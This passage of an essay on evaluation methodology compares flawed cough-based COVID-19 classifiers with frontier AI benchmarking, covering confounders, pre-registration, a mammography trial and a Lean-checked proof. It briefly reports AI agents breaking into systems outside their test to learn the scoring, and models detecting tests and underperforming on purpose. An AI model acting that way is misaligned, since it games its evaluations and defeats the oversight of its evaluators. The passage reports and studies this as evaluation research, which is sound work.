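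Differences between countries may also have affected the results. About 150 of the 250 infected people in the new study were in the United States, compared with only 150 of the 1,150 uninfected people. A program that detected only whether a recording was American would have an AUC of (1 + 0.60 − 0.13) / 2 = 0.73. If most of the infected participants in the pilot were instead in India, an algorithm that had learned to associate Indian recordings with infection would have wrongly flagged many uninfected people in the new study. ResApp said that the pilot results were consistent across locations, so an extreme imbalance of this kind is unlikely to have driven them. But neither the pilot announcement nor the annual report gives the number of infected people from each country.

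ResApp could have narrowed down the causes by publishing separate scores for each country and a score for symptoms alone. Pfizer did not need to wait for those scores, because its contract depended only on whether the algorithm worked.

### Plans fixed in advance and private test sets

Choosing which result to report can raise a score even if every participant is new to the classifier. Suppose a team builds 20 classifiers that can't detect the disease at all and tests each on the same 100 infected and 100 uninfected people. The AUCs will scatter around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the 20 results are independent, the best will be about 0.58 on average. The team may believe that this classifier detects a weak signal, but it would score about 0.50 on another 200 people.

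An analysis plan fixed in advance prevents this by specifying which result will be the main one before anyone has seen the data, as the UK study's plan did. It should specify the classifier, threshold and participants to be used, and what score would count as failure. Choosing the best of 20 results adds only about 0.08 here, so such selection can't by itself explain the AUCs above 0.90 in the cough literature. A plan also doesn't remove confounders, because a team can commit in advance to testing on a biased dataset.

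With a private test set, someone other than the developer holds the data. The developer submits a classifier or a set of predictions, and the holder returns a score. The holder has to limit the number of attempts, as the ComParE organisers did.

Private tests are harder to keep private when they are used on frontier models. Most of these models run only on the developer's computers, so whoever holds the test has to send the questions there. ARC Prize calls the set it uses for such models "semi-private" for this reason. It helps if the developer agrees not to store the questions, but outsiders can't easily check that it keeps the agreement.

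Keeping test questions secret also makes errors in them harder to find. Outsiders could investigate the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. If the problems had been private, everyone would have depended on whoever held them to notice the faults. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the questions, let independent experts inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and release each set once it is no longer in use.

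### What the medical checklists ask

Medical researchers have written many of these precautions into checklists. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that a paper on a medical prediction model should report, whether the model is a simple formula or a neural network. They include:

- when and where the researchers collected the data,
- how they chose the threshold,
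- how the training and test data differ,
- whether there was a protocol and where to find it,
- how well the model performed, with uncertainty ranges, including for important groups of people.

TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a study can satisfy the item on protocols by stating that it had none. That is still useful, because readers then know that the researchers could have chosen their main result after seeing the data. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer to speak of evaluating a model, which fits what happened when the tuberculosis classifiers were tried in Lima.

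*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging the quality of a study. It has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Several of the questions cover problems that came up in the cough studies.

| What PROBAST+AI asks | Where audio studies had the problem |
|---|---|
| Did researchers measure and process the inputs in a similar way for everyone? | In the ComParE data, every recording with a low sample rate was positive |
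| Did the choice of participants produce a representative dataset? | In the UK study, about 99% of infected people came through one programme |
| Did researchers measure the inputs without knowing the outcome? | In the UK study, participants recorded themselves after learning their test results |
| Did researchers keep training data out of the test? | Some early cough papers had the same people in both sets |

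The tool also works for other kinds of audio diagnosis. The systematic review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* used it to assess models that estimate people's health from their voices.

But a checklist can only prompt people to look for a problem. The ComParE organisers would probably have answered yes to the first question in the table when they launched the competition, because they didn't yet know about the sample rates. Internal validation can also satisfy the tool. One question is whether researchers avoided relying only on "apparent performance", the score on the training data, and cross-validation meets that requirement. If they used cross-validation, a further question is whether they repeated every step of development in each round. A team that picks its features or settings using all the participants lets information from the test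 groups into the model.

None of the checklist's 34 questions specifically covers a test on silent recordings, a comparison of people with the same symptoms or a test at another hospital. A study could do well on the checklist without showing what its classifier had learned.

### A trial with 105,934 women

Some medical AI claims have held up under much stronger study designs. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that tested AI in routine breast cancer screening.

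Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the standard method. In the other group, software scored each scan's risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The paper reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

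Random assignment tends to balance even confounders that nobody has thought of. The UK study could match people only on what its questionnaire had recorded. In the Swedish trial, the women's ages, symptoms, clinics and scanners should have been similar in both groups because chance alone decided which group each woman joined. The median ages were 53.8 and 53.7. Chance can still produce differences, but with more than 50,000 women in each group they should be small.

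| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, a 12% reduction. The uncertainty range runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

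The protocol set out to show that the AI method was not meaningfully worse, which statisticians call a non-inferiority trial. The researchers had decided beforehand that they needed to rule out an increase of 20% or more. The top of the range was an 18% increase, so the method narrowly passed. If they had set out to show a reduction, the same data would have counted as a failure. Because they fixed the claim in advance, they could not choose between the two after seeing the results.

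Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected plus interval, that were found at screening. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of about 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. So most of the extra cancers that raised sensitivity would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years.

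Finding these cancers early may save lives, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Sensitivity counts both kinds equally. If AI had found the same 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%. It is somewhat reassuring that, according to Lund University, the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types. Gommers and colleagues present the comparison of cancer types as descriptive, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

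The trial tested radiologists using the software, and the radiologists still made the decisions. It doesn't show that the software could detect 80.5% of cancers alone, or which features of a scan the software relies on. The software could be using a shortcut, such as a feature of certain scanners. That would matter if a hospital with different equipment adopted it, but it wouldn't change the finding that this group of clinics found more cancers with less reading and no more false alarms. A randomised trial can establish that a tool is useful without establishing how it works, which is roughly the reverse of what a silence test does.

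### Who checks claims about frontier models

Frontier models have no equivalent of the Swedish trial for most of the abilities developers announce. Outside confirmation comes mainly from a few government bodies, non-profits and companies that run benchmarks.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Developers have given it access to models before release under voluntary agreements. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Developers have sometimes provided versions with safeguards removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do.

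METR mainly evaluates how well models work independently on long tasks. For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, it had access to the model before release and could read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users can't see in full. It also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. This gave the company under evaluation a veto, though it doesn't mean that the staff changed the conclusions.

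Organisations with private benchmarks, such as ARC Prize and Epoch AI, can test a released model through the same paid service that any customer uses. They don't need the developer's permission, which makes them more independent, but they usually learn less about the model.

An outside test of an AI model can give a very different result from the developer's own, as happened with OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that the unreleased model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's funding. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

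Epoch AI used 290 problems, so a score of 25% would have meant about 72 correct answers and 10% about 29, a gap far too large to be luck. But OpenAI may have used more computing power or better tools, and it had tested on an earlier set of 180 problems. The o3 it released was also a different model from the one it had tested in December. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, which led outsiders to ask about contamination, although the difference in scores did not prove it.

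As with ResApp, the second test showed that people could not rely on the first figure for the product they were given, but it left several explanations open. The ResApp contract at least specified which algorithm the study would test. A comparable agreement for a frontier model would have to name the exact version, the tools it may use, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the score that counts as confirmation. Otherwise a developer can respond to a disappointing result by saying, perhaps correctly, that the evaluator tested something else.

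Evaluators also have to protect the test from the model itself, so a test's validity now depends partly on its security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems outside their test, apparently to learn how it was scored.

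## How far the lessons carry over to frontier models

### Where the shortcut comes from

A cough classifier learns its shortcuts from labelled recordings, and anyone who has those recordings can check them for shortcuts. The ComParE organisers found the low sample rates that way. Developers of frontier models keep most of their training data closed, so an outside evaluator has to start by checking the test for anything that could give the answer away. The clue may be in a question's wording or its answer options, as with the image questions that models answered without the images.

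The confound may also be in the grader. The cough studies had no real equivalent, because a swab result doesn't depend on the classifier's output. A frontier model produces text or code, which automatic tests or another AI model then grade. An answer can score well because it suits the grader, like the programming fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests although maintainers would have rejected them. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British evaluators' first year of testing, describes using AI models to grade open-ended answers against experts' marking schemes and calibrating those graders with human experts' scores. The institute still advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

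In other ways, frontier models are easier to evaluate. A cough classifier usually trains and tests on the same collection, so its training data pairs every cue common to the collection with the labels. A frontier model must have learned the cue elsewhere. The small text-only model that outscored radiologists had first trained on questions from the same benchmark.

Language models are also easier to retest. To test a cough classifier again, researchers have to find and record more infected people, but an evaluator can give a language model a thousand new questions in an afternoon. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) makes a similar comparison with psychology, where it is hard to test the same people on many different abilities.

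### Rates and existence

The MIT team's 98.5% measured how often its system was right and, like any rate, depended on who was in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the same problem for language models in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, it will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from a standard set.

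An existence claim is only a claim that a system can do a particular thing. One success is enough to establish it if the success can be checked and could not have been luck. A proof of a famous open problem is enough, because nobody can guess a long proof, but one correct COVID-19 diagnosis is not, because a coin toss is right half the time.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that certain solutions of an equation all lie on a single line. These solutions govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

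The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

1. The formal statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the final theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched exactly.
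4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outside groups had written in other programming languages.

None of these checks depends on how Claude and Alpöge found the proof. They could have relied on half-remembered arguments, lucky guesses or thousands of failed attempts, and the theorem would be just as true. There was also no published proof for Claude to memorise, so the simplest form of contamination can't explain the result.

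Construct validity still matters for a computer-checked proof, mostly in the first check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard that set out the four checks, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but it would accept a proof of a statement that somebody accidentally made too easy.

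A similar mismatch can arise without any error in the code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper's main theorem.

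The checking program is a grader too, and it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked. Breitner therefore wrote a checker that is mathematically proven never to accept a false proof, and the Riemann proof passed it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the crudest way to cheat, adding the conclusion as an assumption. Few benchmark graders are checked this thoroughly.

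### What one proof leaves open

The proof shows that Alpöge and Claude could find it together, but not that Claude could have found it alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting by Quanta Magazine that Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with the model. Nobody compared this with Alpöge working alone, but mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis without AI for well over a century, so it is hard to believe that Claude added little. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so they are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's guidance.

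The proof also gives no success rate. Estimating one requires counting the failures, as *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) does. The best system in that paper resolved 9 of 353 open problems (2.5%) from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences (8.9%). Each success is an existence claim that Lean has settled, but the percentages depend on which open problems were in the collections and on the models available in early 2026.

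A low success rate matters much less when a reliable checker is available. If a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in 300 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the proof checker Lean will reject the failures. A system that gave correct medical advice 1% of the time would be useless, because patients have no program to filter out the other 99%. Proofs are therefore poor evidence of how reliable a model is in work that nobody can easily check.

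*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that it had been reasonable to ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easier for it. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis largely answers this question, because it was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Naming the target beforehand works much like an analysis plan, though a loose one, since nobody had agreed to publish the failures. At least one failure did get attention. Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* reports an unsuccessful AI attempt on the hypothesis that still led a mathematician to a breakthrough.

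### Low scores that hide an ability

Most of the cough literature's errors made classifiers look better than they were. With frontier models, errors that make a model look worse than it is can be just as large. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors in software. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The model is long out of date, but the example shows how much a score can depend on the testers' choices.

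Scaffolding is only one form of elicitation. The AI Security Institute also rewrites prompts, adjusts the model's settings, trains it further on similar tasks and tries to get around its safeguards. Getting around safeguards matters because a refusal counts as a wrong answer on most tests, as it did for Claude 4.6 Opus on the scrambled mathematics problems.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform. Recent experiments have found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some score lower when the prompt gives them a reason to. It is much less clear how often this happens in real evaluations, because a model that hid an ability well would look the same as one that lacked it.

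These problems make it hard to show that a model can't do something. If a model fails a task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate under those conditions is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. But this bound holds only for that prompt and those tools. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% was also measured under particular conditions, and more attempts with the same scaffolding would not have revealed the 71%.

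Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that behavioural tests cannot put an upper limit on a model's abilities. They are right about the unconditional claim that a model "cannot" do something, but evaluators can test a narrower claim, such as that three expert teams, each with a month and full access, failed to get the model to do it. Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this for deliberate misuse, where only the abilities that people can bring out matter, as long as the evaluators are better at bringing them out than the attackers. The narrower claim is less reassuring if the concern is a model acting on its own, because the model might use an ability that the testers missed.

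A claim that a model lacks an ability therefore needs its own validation. Medical laboratories use a positive control, a sample known to contain the virus, and don't trust negative results if the test misses it. An evaluator could similarly train a model to hide an ability, then ask colleagues who don't know how it was hidden to bring it out. If they failed, their negative results on other models would mean little. Even a success would only cover abilities that people already know how to test. Barnett and Thiergart make the related point that further training can bring out an ability to exploit known kinds of software flaw but not undiscovered kinds, because no examples exist to train on.

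Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, they select prompts that happen to work on those tasks. The institute avoids this by refining prompts on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another, just as cough researchers keep training and test recordings separate.

A model can complete a task by finding the human solution in the project's history, so success sets a lower limit on its ability only if the grader would have rejected that route. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that a successful task "conclusively establishes" the ability behind it is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it holds for a Lean proof of a carefully vetted statement.

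### A shortcut that works

One possible objection is that the cue doesn't matter if the answers are right. Someone who gets a correct COVID-19 warning has no reason to care whether the software detected a trace of the virus or just a cough.

The invented phone detector fails even by this standard, because people at home don't use the hospital's tablet. Symptoms are a better cue, since infection causes them wherever people are. The first row of the table uses the symptom rates that Coppock and colleagues assumed for the general population, and the other rows are invented. In every row, 2% of people are infected and the software flags everyone with symptoms.

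| Conditions | Infected with symptoms | Uninfected with symptoms | AUC | Flagged people who are infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 20% | 0.73 | 6.2% |
| Flu season | 65% | 45% | 0.60 | 2.9% |
| Flu season and a milder variant | 40% | 45% | 0.48 | 1.8% |

In ordinary conditions, a flag raises the estimated chance that a person is infected from 2% to about 6%. That could be useful, although asking about symptoms would work as well and cost less. In flu season, the flag is almost useless, and with a milder variant it is slightly worse than guessing. The software is the same in each case and would still score just as well on the original test set.

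But real signs of disease can fail in the same way, as the rattle did in the second city. All diagnostic signs depend on conditions to some extent, so it is more useful to ask whether people know what those conditions are.

Much of the harm from the symptom cue therefore comes from calling the software a COVID-19 detector. A clinic that knows it detects coughing illnesses can expect false alarms in flu season and stop using it until spring, but a clinic that believes it detects the virus has no reason to stop, because its numbers look the same as before. The practical argument is reasonable for an honestly described product with a narrow use, but it doesn't support the claim that COVID-19 can be detected from a cough.

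Some shortcuts that work for a frontier model on a test don't work in real use. A patient asking about a rash doesn't supply five possible diagnoses, so skill at picking the likeliest option from a list is no use. Other shortcuts are more like the symptom cue and still work outside the test. A model that recognises a common kind of programming problem and adapts a familiar solution will do well on routine work. That is a reasonable approach, but it doesn't justify a developer's claim that the model can solve unfamiliar problems. Frontier models are also more exposed to changing conditions than a cough app, because people use them for many different tasks, and a cue that is reliable in one may be missing in another.

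### Correlations or intended uses

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid, and researchers have begun to have the same argument about tests of language models. Freiesleben defends the view that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. Under this view, a concept such as reasoning gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which together form a "nomological network". For example, a reasoning score should rise with scores on sequence puzzles, logic problems and working memory, and be mostly unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers first write down the relations they expect, then build the tests, run many models on them and see whether the correlations match.

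A benchmark should have both convergent validity, meaning its scores correlate with measures they should be related to in theory, and discriminant validity, meaning they don't correlate with measures they should be unrelated to. If a mathematics benchmark correlates at least as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, it may be measuring general test-taking skill. Freiesleben adds that people who want to use a score to predict success in practical work, such as filling in tax forms, should check that it does.

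The cough studies show how correlations can mislead. Two tests built from the invented hospital recordings would agree because they shared a flaw, and only a discriminant check against device type would expose it. Likewise, if contamination raised every language model's scores by a similar amount, as Xiao and Cheng suspect, correlations between benchmarks would still look normal.

The other view, from the psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, is that each interpretation and use of a test score needs its own support, so a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. The UK classifier's 0.846 might support a claim that it can pick out people who are probably ill, but it doesn't support using the classifier to tell COVID-19 from flu. This view fits the argument about shortcuts, since a cue can be acceptable for one use and not for another.

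Freiesleben objects that this approach gives researchers little help in deciding what they are measuring. This is a small problem for a cough test, because everyone agrees on what an infection is, but a bigger one for "reasoning", because people draw broad conclusions from that word about what else a model can do. The two approaches can also work together, with the network defining the term and separate evidence supporting each use. A buyer with one task in mind is probably better off starting with evidence about that use, while a developer who announces a general ability needs both approaches.

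A third view, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, is that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. Coppock and colleagues were trying to establish something close to this, and they could try because an infection is a physical fact that a swab can detect independently. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet defend such a strict standard for language models, since researchers who study the models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. For many abilities, including reasoning, evaluators can only check a test against other tests, which is probably the biggest limit on the comparison with cough classifiers.

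When the correlations don't match the theory, either the test or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers are still learning how to validate benchmarks. For the theory, Freiesleben recommends starting with a well-tested one about human abilities, so that "reasoning" keeps roughly its everyday meaning. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls such a top-down approach misguided, because humans and language models are different kinds of system.

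### The structured capabilities model

Kearns prefers to start from the scores. If many benchmarks measure a few underlying abilities, each with its own errors, a statistical model can estimate those abilities from the pattern of results. Psychologists have long done this with factor analysis, which estimates a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that explain why scores rise and fall together.

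With language models, an obvious candidate for such a quantity is size. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so a factor that looks like general ability might only be the number of parameters. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" therefore includes size explicitly:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

adjusted score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

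A loading measures how strongly a benchmark depends on a capability. The remainder lets two models of the same size differ, and the error term covers quirks of a single benchmark, such as a confusing answer format.

The scores need adjusting because guessing sets a floor and 100% sets a ceiling. Apart from constants that Kearns fits for each task, the adjusted score is log[(score − guessing rate) / (1 − score)]. On a two-option task, a rise from 90% to 95% then counts exactly twice as much as a rise from 70% to 75%.

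Kearns applied this to 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and language questions. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and a feel for language, and the third as keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size.

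A result in the thesis undermines this explanation. Kearns fitted a version that used the adjusted scores but left out size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the full model. So the dominant factor disappeared because of the adjustment for guessing and ceilings, not because the model included size. All three large factors in the full model still rise with size. Including size did improve two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity, so it may be worth doing for other reasons.

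Kearns then tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict results on a task left out of the estimation. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, the method estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted them to the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that doesn't separate out the quirks of individual benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant. The new method had lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the methods were equally good. A single task accounted for about 70% of the total improvement.

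The 4,395 models also provide less evidence than 4,395 independent models would, because many openly available models are slightly altered copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac had earlier narrowed a set of 3,862 models from the same leaderboard to 591 to remove near-duplicates. Applying the method to frontier models would be harder still, because most of their developers don't publish parameter counts.

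Even the held-out tasks were similar to the rest, since all 19 tasks were multiple-choice questions from one public collection. Kearns acknowledges that this limits how far the results apply and that the analysis can't show what causes the scores. The error term can absorb a flaw in one task. But if a model had trained on the answers to the whole collection, its scores would rise on all 19 tasks, and the analysis would treat the rise as greater ability.
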